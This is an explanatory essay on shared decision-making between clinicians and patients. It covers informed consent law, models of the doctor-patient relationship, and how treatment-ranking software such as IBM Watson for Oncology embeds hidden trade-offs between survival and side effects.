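# Shared decision-making in medicine and when patients' values should enter a machine-assisted treatment decision

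## Shared decision-making and systems that recommend treatments

In shared decision-making, a clinician and a patient exchange evidence and values and agree on a treatment. It is the professional norm for medical choices that have no single right answer. Some of these choices now also involve a recommending system, which is software that lists, filters, ranks or singles out treatments for a particular patient.

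*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes an invented patient, Alice, who must choose between chemotherapy, which might lengthen her life but would probably cause severe discomfort, and palliative care, which would aim to keep her comfortable. Alice hopes to live long enough to see her granddaughter born, and her doctor, Bob, judges that chemotherapy suits her best.

Her case shows how values differ from preferences. Values are what matters to a person in a health decision, such as living longer, avoiding side effects or staying independent. A preference is how desirable a person finds one option or outcome compared with another. Alice values being there for the birth more than comfort, so she prefers chemotherapy. But her preference also depends on how likely chemotherapy is to keep her alive until the birth. If that were unlikely, she would have good reason to switch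 to palliative care, even though her values had not changed.

A preference-sensitive decision is one with more than one medically reasonable option, where the best option depends on the patient's values. Early breast cancer is the textbook example. *A Typology of Shared Decision Making, Informed Consent, and Simple Consent* (Whitney, McGuire and McCullough, 2004) points out that mastectomy (removing the whole breast) and lumpectomy (removing only the tumour) followed by radiation have indistinguishable cure rates. Some women want the breast removed so they can stop worrying about recurrence. Others care more about body image and sexuality, and cost, travel and time off work also matter. By contrast, most doctors and patients see no real choice when a man has a gunshot wound to the abdomen and unstable vital signs. He may refuse surgery, but he would probably die without it.

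### From paternalism to a shared decision

For many decades doctors mostly made such choices themselves, based on what they took to be the patient's interest. Charles, Whelan and Gafni (1999) call this approach paternalism in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*

American courts were among the first to object. They heard patients who alleged that they would have refused a procedure had they known its risks, and one of these cases, *Salgo v Leland Stanford Jr University Board of Trustees* (1957), produced the term "informed consent". Childress and Childress (2020), in *What Does the Evolution From Informed Consent to Shared Decision Making*, describe a weakness in the new doctrine, which concentrated on what the doctor disclosed and paid little attention to what the patient understood. In practice, doctors relied mostly on a form, and getting it signed often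 fell to junior doctors.

The ethicist Robert Veatch wrote of "sharing of decision-making" in 1972. The idea gained official standing in 1982, when the President's Commission published *Making Health Care Decisions*, a report on informed consent that the US Congress had ordered. The Commission rejected both medical paternalism, which it traced to a Hippocratic text advising physicians to conceal most things from the patient, and "patient sovereignty", in which the doctor supplies information and technical skill on command and never tries to influence the choice. It concluded that valid consent is a process of shared decision-making based on mutual respect and participation.

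The Commission first pointed out that medical criteria often don't single out one best treatment. Doctors can treat a slipped disc with surgery or with medication and bed rest, and a patient who once became depressed during a long spell in bed may sensibly accept the greater risk of surgery. What is "indicated" therefore depends partly on the patient's needs and values. The Commission then gave a reason it considered more important. Even if an expert "(or a computer)" could make the decision better, the worth of the individual is a reason to let patients decide about their own care. Doctors at the time seem to have misread what patients wanted. In the Commission's survey, 72% of the public said they would prefer to decide jointly with their physician once they had heard the alternatives, while 88% of physicians believed that patients wanted the doctor to choose for them.

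The phrase stayed loose for years. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, tried to pin it down, with life-threatening illnesses in mind where several treatments exist and much is uncertain. They proposed four characteristics:

- at least two people take part, the physician and the patient;
- both share information;
- both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment;
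- they reach an agreement on the treatment to carry out.

By this test a doctor who explains everything well and then decides alone has shared information and nothing more.

*Choosing treatments and the role of shared decision-making* (2020) documents how law and policy followed unevenly. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients what a reasonable patient would consider important, even if a responsible body of physicians disagrees. Sweden's Patient Act of the same year gives patients the right to explain what they want to happen and lets them decide how far to use it. Physicians have been slow to change their practice.

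The principle behind the norm is also part of the modern successor to the Hippocratic Oath, the World Medical Association's (WMA) *Declaration of Geneva*, which since its 2017 revision has committed physicians to respect "the autonomy and dignity of my patient". *The Revised Declaration of Geneva* (Parsa-Parsi, 2017) explains that the working group on the revision, chaired by the German Medical Association, compared the pledge with the WMA's other ethical documents and found that it lacked any explicit recognition of patient autonomy. The group also moved the clauses on patients' rights to the beginning. However, the pledge does not mention shared decision-making or specify any other procedure for respecting autonomy.

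### What the norm is, and what it is not

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) defines shared decision-making as a process in which the patient and health professional recognise that there is a decision to make, compare the reasonable options and discuss the consequences that matter. They then agree on a plan that follows the patient's informed preferences.

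Informed consent requires less than shared decision-making. At a minimum, the patient hears about a proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives, then says yes or no. But informed consent applies even when there is only one realistic option, while shared decision-making does not. Whitney and colleagues recommend informed consent when a decision is high-risk and shared decision-making when there is more than one reasonable option. For low-risk decisions, they consider "simple consent" enough, in which the doctor explains the plan and the patient goes along with it, perhaps just by filling the prescription.

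| | One reasonable option | Two or more reasonable options |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | Gunshot wound to the abdomen: informed consent | Early breast cancer: informed consent and shared decision-making |
| **Low risk** | Low potassium caused by a diuretic: simple consent | Raised cholesterol, with lifestyle changes alone or with medication: simple consent and shared decision-making |

Both risk and certainty are matters of degree, and doctors will disagree about where a given case belongs. The table shows the extremes.

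Shared decision-making differs from leaving the choice to the patient alone. Childress and Childress quote a poem by Marcia Lynch in which a woman with terminal breast cancer addresses her doctor, who has told her "Surgery, radiation or death" and left her to decide without help. Under the shared model, the clinician may advise and recommend, and the patient keeps the final say. Patients may also hand the decision back to a doctor they trust. According to the President's Commission, however, they cannot insist on treatment outside the bounds of acceptable practice.

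Some ethicists find shared decision-making incoherent because they don't see how two people can share a decision that the patient has the legal right to make. Childress and Childress grant that "sharing" sounds too weak for someone who holds that right, and they report that even defenders of the norm concede that "assisted decision making" might describe it better. The objection applies more to the word than to the practice, since a patient can have the final say and still reach a decision through joint discussion.

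A more consequential disagreement is about what patients bring to that discussion. In narrow models of shared decision-making, the professional provides neutral information and the patient applies clear, settled preferences. In broad models, preferences are often unclear and changing, so the clinician may need to help the patient work them out by asking probing questions and sometimes making a recommendation. Broad models are more realistic about how people choose, but they protect patients less well against undue influence from a paternalistic doctor. Usage also varies. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) applies the name "shared decision making" to the narrow version, in which the doctor provides information and the patient provides values.

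### Four things a recommending system can do

A system that recommends treatments can list the options for a condition, rank them from most to least advisable, or name a single one. It can also filter out treatments that fail some test, such as a drug that reacts badly with another the patient takes. Many systems combine these functions. Filtering is the easiest to overlook because a removed treatment may never appear on the screen.

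American regulation makes some of the same distinctions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, but US law exempts certain decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. Software that lists treatment options can qualify, as can software that ranks them, for example for a patient with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). The software must not replace or direct the professional's judgement, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance does not treat filtering as a separate category, but the functions that can qualify include warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and guidelines on which drugs are on an approved list.

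Software that recommends one specific treatment falls outside the exemption, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules where "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not defined when only one option is clinically appropriate.

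The gap matters for preference-sensitive decisions. Read literally, the concession should not cover these decisions, which by definition have more than one medically reasonable option. Yet one of the FDA's examples is software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgical spine specialist. Although a referral is not yet an operation, the example is close to the slipped disc case that the President's Commission used in 1982 to show that patients can reasonably differ.

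### What these systems are in 2026

The oldest kind of system follows explicit rules. If a patient's record shows an allergy to a drug, the system shows a warning when someone prescribes it. Reminders for preventive care and standard sets of orders for a given disease often work the same way. These tools are so familiar that few people would think of them as artificial intelligence.

Predictive models estimate what will happen to a patient. FDA guidance gives the example of software that supports shared decision-making by estimating the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Such an estimate is not yet a recommendation, though a developer or a clinician can turn a set of estimates into a ranking. The same guidance also describes software that drafts a treatment plan for people with cognitive impairment, based on their diagnosis, other illnesses, age,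 sex and "patient preferences", which a professional then revises and finalises. In principle, then, a system that recommends treatments can take the patient's wishes as an input.

General language models, which generate text in reply to almost any request, do not fit into one category because the same model can list, filter or rank treatments, or name one, depending on what the user asks. According to Di Palma and colleagues, patients increasingly use generative systems before or after consultations, to translate reports into plain language or to prepare questions. A patient may therefore arrive with a ranking that the clinician has never seen. The systems' answers can be fluent but wrong. They sometimes cite sources that do not exist, leave out a patient's other illnesses, or present a population average as confident advice to one person.

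It is harder to judge how far any of this has reached everyday treatment decisions. ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026), a news report on a position paper from the American College of Physicians, describes growing use of AI for clinical decision support. A clinician in the interview study *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* was less impressed, saying that there are many tools and some give "a bit of direction", but none can really make a choice in the clinic. This is one person's experience, but it fits the profession's official position, set out in the World Medical Association's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), that AI should strengthen human judgement without replacing it and that humans should remain accountable.

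However, a system can affect a choice without making it. Di Palma and colleagues propose a practical test, under which an AI system's influence is material when someone uses its output as a reason for selecting, excluding or prioritising an option, or for deciding how urgent care is. A ranked list can meet that test even if the doctor and patient make every decision themselves.

### The question of order

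Doctors recommended treatments long before computers did. Whitney and colleagues observe that the physician is usually the first to propose a course of action. They call this "decisional priority", where "priority" means coming first, not ranking higher. A computer system can now recommend a treatment before the physician does. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), McDougall brought the issue into medical ethics by asking what such systems mean for the ideal of shared decision-making, using IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for cancer care, as the example.

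Descriptions of shared decision-making differ on the order of steps. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* (Macri and Roberts, 2023), the clinician explains the illness, asks what matters most to the patient, and only then goes through the options. In *Choosing treatments and the role of shared decision-making*, the clinician and patient first come to understand the evidence on the options, and the patient's informed values then shape the choice.

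A recommending system can rank the options before anyone asks for the patient's values (ranking first) or afterwards (values first). Suppose Alice's doctor opens the consultation with a list that already ranks palliative care above chemotherapy, and only then asks her what she is hoping for. She can still tell him about her granddaughter and turn down the first option. This raises the question of whether he has respected her autonomy.

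## What equal partnership asks of clinician and patient

Whether Bob has respected Alice's autonomy depends on what he owed her. Writers on shared decision-making often call clinician and patient equal partners. They have equal standing in the decision, even though only one of them has been to medical school. Bob knows much more about what chemotherapy does to people, and Alice knows much more about what a few extra months would be worth to her, but knowing more about one part of the decision doesn't entitle either of them to make it alone.

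Some ethicists doubt that even this much equality is possible. Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship*, discuss a proposal that self-monitoring apps could turn medicine into something like customer service, with rights and responsibilities balanced between doctor and patient. They object that patients are vulnerable and know less than their doctors, and that the relationship might become purely transactional. They also cite authors who want to keep some of the imbalance. On that view, a doctor with a duty to act in the patient's interest necessarily holds power that the patient lacks, and this duty makes trust possible.

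These points describe most consultations fairly, but they rule out equal standing only if it requires equal power, which it need not. An alternative is to accept that the stronger party has to do more of the work. *What value structure underlies shared decision making?*, an analysis of 55 models of the process, gives this reading some support. It concludes that support from the professional and a secure relationship help patients to exercise autonomy, an idea that philosophers develop as relational autonomy.

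### Four conditions and the duties behind them

Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997) stated their four conditions for a shared decision in very general terms. Professional guidance in the United Kingdom supplies much of the detail. In *Decision making and consent* (2020), the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates the country's doctors, uses "must" for legal or ethical duties and "should" for duties that may not apply in every situation. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, published one on shared decision-making in 2021.

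Shared decision-making requires both the clinician and the patient to take part, so the clinician has to tell the patient that there is a choice to make. NICE asks professionals to ensure that people understand they can take part as fully as they want. Clinicians should also ask whether the patient would like a relative, friend or advocate to join in, partly because a companion can help the patient explain what matters to them and remember what the clinician said.

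Doctor and patient then have to inform each other. The doctor usually explains the diagnosis, the outlook, the options (including doing nothing), and the likely benefits, harms and uncertainties of each. NICE gives detailed advice on presenting numbers. It advises clinicians, for example, to compare 7 in 100 with 20 in 100 rather than 1 in 14 with 1 in 5, and to say both that a treatment works for 97 people out of 100 and that it fails for 3.

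The patient's side of the exchange is easier to neglect. Under the GMC guidance, doctors must try to find out the needs, values and priorities that influence a patient's decision, and they should not assume how much different outcomes matter to the patient. They should also ask what risks the patient would accept to achieve a particular result. No doctor can describe every possible side effect, so the GMC wants doctors to tailor the discussion to what matters to the patient, which is hard to do without knowing anything about the patient's values.

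The third condition, that both parties take steps to build a consensus, is the hardest to define. NICE expects clinicians to explain what each option is meant to achieve and discuss how well that fits the patient's aims. They should then check that the patient's choice is consistent with what the patient has said matters, and accept that patients may weigh benefits and risks differently from their professionals. Patients who want a say also have to reveal something of what they care about and hear out a doctor who sees the matter differently.

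Finally, the clinician and patient have to agree on a treatment that both are willing to go ahead with, though neither has to believe it is the best treatment imaginable. NICE recommends that they also agree when to review the decision, and that the clinician record what the patient said was important in making it. Patients can change their minds at any time.

Real consultations don't always fit neatly into one model. In *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999), Charles, Gafni and Whelan revised their framework to separate the steps of a decision and allow the approach to change during the conversation. They also recognised approaches between the main models. For instance, a doctor and patient could exchange information as partners but leave most of the final weighing of the options to one of them.

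### Should the clinician discuss the patient's values?

Sharing information about values is different from questioning those values. Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) distinguishes four ways of handling patients' values.

| Model | The patient's values | The clinician's role |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Doctor and patient share objective standards of what is best | Chooses what best promotes the patient's health and encourages the patient to consent |
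| Informative | The patient has fixed values and knows them | Supplies the facts and carries out the patient's choice |
| Interpretive | The patient's values are unclear or in conflict | Helps the patient work out what they want and which treatment fits |
| Deliberative | The patient's values can develop through discussion | Argues for the health-related values that seem most worth pursuing, without coercion |

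"Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship" describes how four kinds of doctor would advise a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who has recently divorced and gone back to work. The paternalistic doctor tells her that a few months of hardship are worth the chance of extra years of life. The informative doctor gives her the figures for each treatment and waits for her to decide. The interpretive doctor notices that she seems torn between treating the cancer as fully as possible and getting her life back in order, and helps her think that through. The deliberative doctor recommends that she join a trial of chemotherapy, partly because the results could help other women.

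Emanuel and Emanuel considered the deliberative model best for most situations, although they accepted that the others are sometimes appropriate, such as paternalism in an emergency. The philosopher Dan Brock had already argued against the division of labour behind the informative model in *The Ideal of Shared Decision Making Between Physicians and Patients* (1991), holding that the clinician should also examine the patient's values with them.

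The case for questioning a patient's first answer is that people facing a frightening illness can misjudge what would serve their own aims. A patient may give a passing fear more weight than they would on reflection, or may never have had to choose between longer life and independence before. A doctor who simply accepts the first answer leaves the patient to work through these difficulties alone.

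The case against clinicians having moral discussions with patients, apart from the risk of undue influence, is that medical training gives clinicians no authority on how to live. Patients also come for treatment and may not want such a discussion.

In the interpretive model, the doctor tests a patient's choice against the patient's own wishes. Bob might ask Alice whether she has considered that chemotherapy could leave her too ill to enjoy the birth, which is a question about how her wishes fit together. In the deliberative model, he could also argue that she ought to care more about her comfort. That argument needs a stronger justification than the question does, because Bob can demonstrate a mistake about the effects of chemotherapy, but it is much less clear how he could show that Alice's priorities are wrong.

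The GMC's position is closest to the interpretive model. Doctors must explore patients' values, and they may check a patient's understanding when a choice seems inconsistent with the patient's own beliefs, but the guidance contains no general invitation to improve those beliefs.

### What the law requires

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a doctor who had made a value judgement without telling her patient. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan thought that serious injury to the baby was very unlikely,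 and that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she considered against their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

The court found in Montgomery's favour and held that doctors must take reasonable care to ensure that a patient knows of any material risks in a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk counts as material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the same situation, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that it would matter to this particular patient. The judges took the second part of the test from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*, about a patient who was blind in one eye and faced a risk to the other.

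Doctors therefore cannot rely on percentages alone to decide what they must disclose. The importance of a risk depends partly on the patient's life and on what they hope to gain from treatment. The judges described the doctor's role as involving dialogue, which a signed consent form cannot replace. Doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, and they may act without discussion in some emergencies. But they may not withhold information to stop a patient from making what the doctor considers a bad choice.

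Lady Hale, who agreed with the result, doubted that McLellan's view of caesareans was purely medical. It looked to her like a judgement that vaginal birth was morally preferable. Lady Hale wrote that a patient may weigh such things by her own values and may accept the risks of a natural birth or avoid them. Critics of the deliberative model fear that doctors will impose their values in discussion, but in this case the doctor's values decided the matter without any discussion.

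*Montgomery* left open who decides which alternatives are "reasonable". The court considered that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital in 2012 with chest pains. His cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, did not offer him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, had not been clearly diagnosed and he told her he was not in pain. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported Labinjoh. The family argued that she should at least have told him about the option.

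The court ruled against them. A doctor may decide which alternatives are reasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion supports the decision. The judges gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments. If the doctor, with that support, considers only four reasonable, she need not mention the other six. But she must tell the patient about all four, not only the one she prefers, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable too.

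The family's lawyers objected that this undermined the patient's right to choose, because a doctor's view of what is clinically suitable can itself contain a value judgement with which the patient may disagree. The court answered that the family's approach would force doctors to raise treatments they considered inappropriate, overwhelm patients with information, and require doctors to guess what a court might later find reasonable. The ruling applies even when a doctor knows that other responsible doctors would offer the omitted treatment.

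The judges in *McCulloch* accepted that talking to the patient can widen or narrow the range of reasonable alternatives. But the law protects a patient's values much better once there is a shortlist of treatments than while the doctor is drawing it up. A recommending system that filters treatments operates at this earlier, less protected stage. *McCulloch* concerned a doctor's own clinical judgement, and it is uncertain how a court would treat a doctor who had simply adopted a shortlist from software.

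Both judgments, like informed consent in general, require less than the four conditions do, because a doctor can meet the legal duty without building a consensus.

### Three hard cases

Some patients want the doctor to decide. The GMC tells doctors to explain that nobody else can decide for an adult who has capacity, meaning the ability to make that decision at that time. The doctor should find out why the patient is reluctant, since they may be anxious or overwhelmed, and explain that the patient needs some basic information before treatment can go ahead. If the patient refuses even this, the doctor has to judge whether their consent would be valid, which is more likely if the treatment is well established. The Supreme Court was a little more permissive in *Montgomery*, saying that doctors need not discuss risks with someone who makes it clear that they would rather not.

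A patient can therefore hand over the weighing of the options but must still authorise the treatment. "I'll do whatever you advise" can be an autonomous choice, but the doctor then has more need to know the patient's values. If Alice left the weighing to Bob, he could hardly choose well for her without knowing about her granddaughter.

Other patients refuse a treatment that would clearly help them. According to *The right to choose*, an article from the medical defence organisation MDDUS, the English court in *Re MB* held that a competent adult may refuse treatment "for any reason, rational or irrational, or for no reason at all", even if the patient may die as a result. GMC guidance allows the doctor to check that the patient has understood the consequences, but an unwise choice does not by itself show a lack of capacity.

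Patients have no matching right to demand treatment. If a doctor has explored the patient's reasons for requesting a treatment and still believes it would not serve the patient's needs, the doctor should not provide it, but should explain why and mention the right to a second opinion. Treatment therefore requires both doctor and patient to accept it, which is perhaps the clearest sense in which they are equal partners.

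When a patient refuses treatment, Charles and colleagues' last condition, agreement, can go unmet. The patient's right then takes priority, but the clinician must still try to reach agreement. Brock's view is useful here because a doctor who says "it's your decision" and leaves may never learn that the patient has misunderstood the operation or is afraid of something the hospital could easily prevent. A doctor can ask why a patient refuses and still respect the refusal.

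In the third case, the clinician is convinced that one option is best, and both the law and the guidance allow her to say so. In *Montgomery*, the court said that once the patient knows the considerations for and against each option, the doctor is responsible for explaining why she considers one medically preferable. Under the GMC guidance, a doctor who recommends a treatment must give reasons, describe the reasonable alternatives and put no pressure on the patient to accept. Patients seem to want such advice. *Attitudes towards consent and decision making* (2018), research for the GMC, found that people tend to want to be very involved in decisions about their care but also rely on doctors for clear advice. McLellan was entitled to recommend a vaginal birth, but she wrongly concealed the risk because she expected her patient to disagree.

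A clinician can therefore recommend a treatment and still treat the patient as an equal, but avoiding pressure may not be enough. The patient also needs to be able to tell which part of the advice rests on medical evidence and which on a view of what matters. Suppose Bob tells Alice that chemotherapy gives her the best chance of being alive for the birth. That is a medical claim. If he adds that she should therefore have it, he is also assuming something about how much she minds the discomfort. The advice applies her values if he has asked her about this, but otherwise it probably applies his own. Sauerbrei and colleagues' worry about unequal knowledge is strongest here, because Alice has to take Bob's word on the medical claim and may start deferring to him on the value judgment too.

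Under NICE's definition, patient decision aids do not advise people to choose one option over another, so software that ranks treatments is not a patient decision aid. Its output is more like a doctor's recommendation. If a doctor passes on the ranking as advice, the duties to give reasons and describe alternatives would seem to apply to that doctor. These duties would be hard to fulfil if the doctor didn't know why the system ranked one treatment above another.

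### How often clinicians share decisions

Practice falls well short of this. The BMJ's summary of the NICE guideline, *Shared decision-making*, explains that NICE was asked to write the guideline because most health service practitioners and commissioners acknowledge that they do not always involve patients.

Researchers often measure involvement with the OPTION scale (Observing Patient Involvement in Decision Making). According to *Patient Characteristics and the Extent to Which Clinicians Involve Patients* (2024), trained observers score clinicians in recorded consultations on 12 behaviours, each from 0 (minimal effort) to 4 (maximum effort). They then convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

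In *Clinicians' Involvement of Patients in Decision Making* (2013), a video study of public and private practice, the mean score for involving patients was 14.3, or less than 0.6 points out of 4 for each behaviour. The best consultation scored only 31.3. Private consultations averaged 16.5 and public ones 12.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians did best at pointing out that a problem required a decision and that the decision would need a review. None of them asked any patient how involved they wanted to be.

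This is a single study, but *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?* (2025) cites a 2015 review of research using the same scale, which also found low involvement. The scores need careful interpretation because they measure the clinician's visible effort. A family doctor who has known a patient for twenty years might score badly and still choose a treatment that suits the patient's values. That is unlikely to explain scores as low as 14, though, and a doctor cannot tell from long acquaintance how much say a patient wants in a new decision.

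Lack of time is probably part of the explanation. In the GMC's 2018 research, people reported feeling under time pressure to make decisions with general practitioners, and less often with hospital doctors. Under the GMC's guidance, doctors must consider raising a concern if such pressures seriously compromise patients' ability to make informed decisions. Systems that recommend treatments are entering consultations that are often short and in which clinicians may make little effort to involve the patient. A fair test of ranking first would compare it with these consultations as well as with the ideal.

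## How a treatment ranking comes to contain a value judgement

One treatment often offers a better chance of survival while another causes less harm, so a system that ranks them needs a rule for weighing survival against harm. Medical evidence can show how likely each outcome is, but not how much chance of survival is worth giving up to avoid a given harm, because that depends on what the patient cares about.

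### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A patient with cancer can have treatment A, B or C. Disease-free survival here means that the patient is alive after five years and the cancer has not come back.

| Treatment | Chance of five-year disease-free survival | Chance of lasting severe side effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% |
| B | 64% | 15% |
| C | 55% | 5% |

A simple rule gives each treatment a score:

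score = survival − *w* × harm

The weight *w* is the number of percentage points in the chance of survival that the patient would give up to lower the chance of harm by one percentage point. A patient with a *w* of 0.5 would accept a chance of survival up to 5 points lower if the chance of harm fell by 10 points.

Choosing B over A lowers survival by 6 points and harm by 25 points, which is worthwhile for anyone whose *w* is above 6/25, or 0.24. Choosing C over B lowers survival by 9 points and harm by only 10 points, so it is worthwhile only if *w* is above 0.9. Treatment A therefore ranks first when *w* is below 0.24, B ranks first between 0.24 and 0.9, and C ranks first above 0.9.

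| *w* | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 64 | 55 | A, B, C |
| 0.3 | 58 | 59.5 | 53.5 | B, A, C |
| 0.5 | 50 | 56.5 | 52.5 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 30 | 49 | 50 | C, B, A |

The medical facts are the same in every row, yet A can come first or last.

A system that ranks by survival alone has set *w* at zero. If the screen describes the list as treatments in order of survival, its designers can fairly say that they have made no value judgement and have only sorted by one column. But if the screen labels the top treatment "recommended" or "best", that label implies that no reduction in side effects, however large, would justify losing a single point of survival.

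Some parts of a ranking don't depend on *w*. Suppose treatment D has a 60% chance of disease-free survival and a 20% chance of lasting harm. B is better on both counts, so D belongs below B for anyone who wants to survive free of disease and avoid lasting harm. A doctor can defend that part of the ranking on medical grounds, but not the order of A, B and C, which depends on *w*.

Filtering can involve the same judgement. A system that removed every treatment with more than a 30% chance of lasting harm would remove A, even for patients who would have ranked it first.

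The formula also contains choices that are easy to miss. It treats all lasting severe side effects as equally bad, although numb fingers would matter more to a violinist than to most people, and infertility more to someone who wants children. It leaves out time spent in hospital and everything that happens after five years. A more detailed formula could include these things, but each would need its own weight.

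### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which McDougall used as an example, shows how hard it can be to find the weights in a real product. IBM moved into cancer care after its Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. By 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use the system.

The software extracted clinical details from the patient's record, and a doctor checked them and added anything missing. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, which covers 250 cases, lists the main inputs, including the stage of the cancer, symptoms, laboratory results, scans, earlier treatment and "performance status", a measure of how well a patient copes with daily activities. The list does not include what the patient wanted from treatment.

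Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson. For breast cancer, they scored its suggestions on more than 550 test cases, and the developers used the scores to adjust the system, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), a study whose authors included IBM staff. Watson also searched medical journals and textbooks for relevant evidence.

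Watson for Oncology then sorted the treatments into green (recommended), amber (for consideration) and red (not recommended). *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* describes green treatments as those with a strong base of evidence, while McNamara and colleagues say they represent Sloan Kettering's preferred approach. These are different claims, since strong evidence that a treatment prolongs survival doesn't settle whether the gain is worth the side effects.

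Reporters from the health news outlet STAT watched some of the training in 2017 for an article that Scientific American also published, as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Three cancer specialists and five IBM engineers were preparing Watson to advise on bladder cancer, and had to decide what it should recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, but the surgeon said this seldom cured such patients. Another was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation specialist, Marisa Kollmeier, called this "the hard part of this whole game", because there was little evidence and they still had to choose a colour.

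The specialists had to give one answer for all patients in that position, though those patients might well disagree. Some would accept major surgery for a small chance of cure, and others would want to keep their bladder for the time they had left.

The reporters concluded that Watson's recommendations came from the treatment preferences of Sloan Kettering's doctors, rather than from data on how long patients lived after each treatment. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, said openly that the hospital was inserting its own bias, which he defended as the product of vast experience. Experience is a reasonable defence of the doctors' medical judgement, but a weaker defence of their trade-offs between survival and side effects, because doctors can't learn what the next patient will care about from treating thousands of others.

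McDougall describes Watson differently. She says it ranked treatments by outcome statistics for disease-free survival, and that the value behind the ranking was "maximising lifespan". She considered this value generic and essentially covert, and used that as a premise in her moral argument against such systems. The two accounts may describe different parts of the product, if the doctors' training determined the colours and the order was based on survival statistics. But if the reporters were right about the colours, nobody had chosen a value for *w*. The doctors' trade-offs were spread across hundreds of individual decisions, and even the trainers might have struggled to say what overall trade-off they implied.

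McDougall's wording is also a problem because disease-free survival and lifespan are different measures. A treatment can delay the return of a cancer without making anyone live longer, for example if later treatment works well once the cancer is back. In the invented example, suppose that after five years another 10 in 100 patients on A and 18 in 100 on B are alive but their cancer has returned. In total, 80 in 100 are alive on A and 82 on B. A still leads on disease-free survival, but B leads on overall survival, even with *w* at zero. Some patients would choose A anyway because they dread a recurrence. Ranking treatments by disease-free survival therefore already involves a judgement about how much a recurrence matters, before side effects are considered.

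### Where Watson and doctors disagreed

Researchers mostly tested Watson by checking how often it agreed with doctors. Wu, Aseem and colleagues reviewed 26 such studies in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (2026) and found agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease and in places where the recommended treatments were hard to obtain.

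Some of the disagreement had nothing to do with values. In South Korea, for example, national insurance didn't cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. But values probably explain some of it. A hospital director in Taiwan told the STAT reporters that his patients often received lower doses than American patients, to limit side effects, and that his doctors would have to adjust Watson's advice. In terms of the example, doctors there seem to have been using a higher *w*.

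In the study by McNamara and colleagues, three breast cancer specialists at a New Jersey cancer centre reviewed cases drawn from 88 patients, and their choices matched Watson's green group 78.5% of the time. During pilot testing, doctors at the centre had noticed that Watson's options for older women were more aggressive than the doctors were used to. For one 77-year-old with an early-stage tumour, Watson recommended chemotherapy and two of the specialists preferred hormone treatment. But for an 85-year-old whose cancer had spread to five lymph nodes, Watson recommended hormone treatment and all three specialists chose chemotherapy.

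One of the three had worked at Sloan Kettering, and she agreed with the green group more often than her colleagues did (84% of the time, compared with 75%). The difference could be due to chance, but one would expect it if Watson's recommendations reflected the habits of a particular hospital.

Agreement is also weak evidence that the advice suited the patients. The specialists received case descriptions that covered age, tumour type, test results and other illnesses, but not the women's wishes. A specialist and Watson could therefore have agreed on a treatment that the woman would not have chosen.

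### What became of the product

Lohr (2021) reported in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* that IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology and had discontinued a related product for analysing cancer genes at the end of 2020. Many of the current and former IBM staff he interviewed blamed the company's early emphasis on big, difficult projects. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had recommended starting with something narrower, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a specific drug.

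In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell data and analytics assets from its health business to the private equity firm Francisco Partners. The deal did not include the core Watson technology (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The business is now called Merative (Medtech Insight, *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses*).

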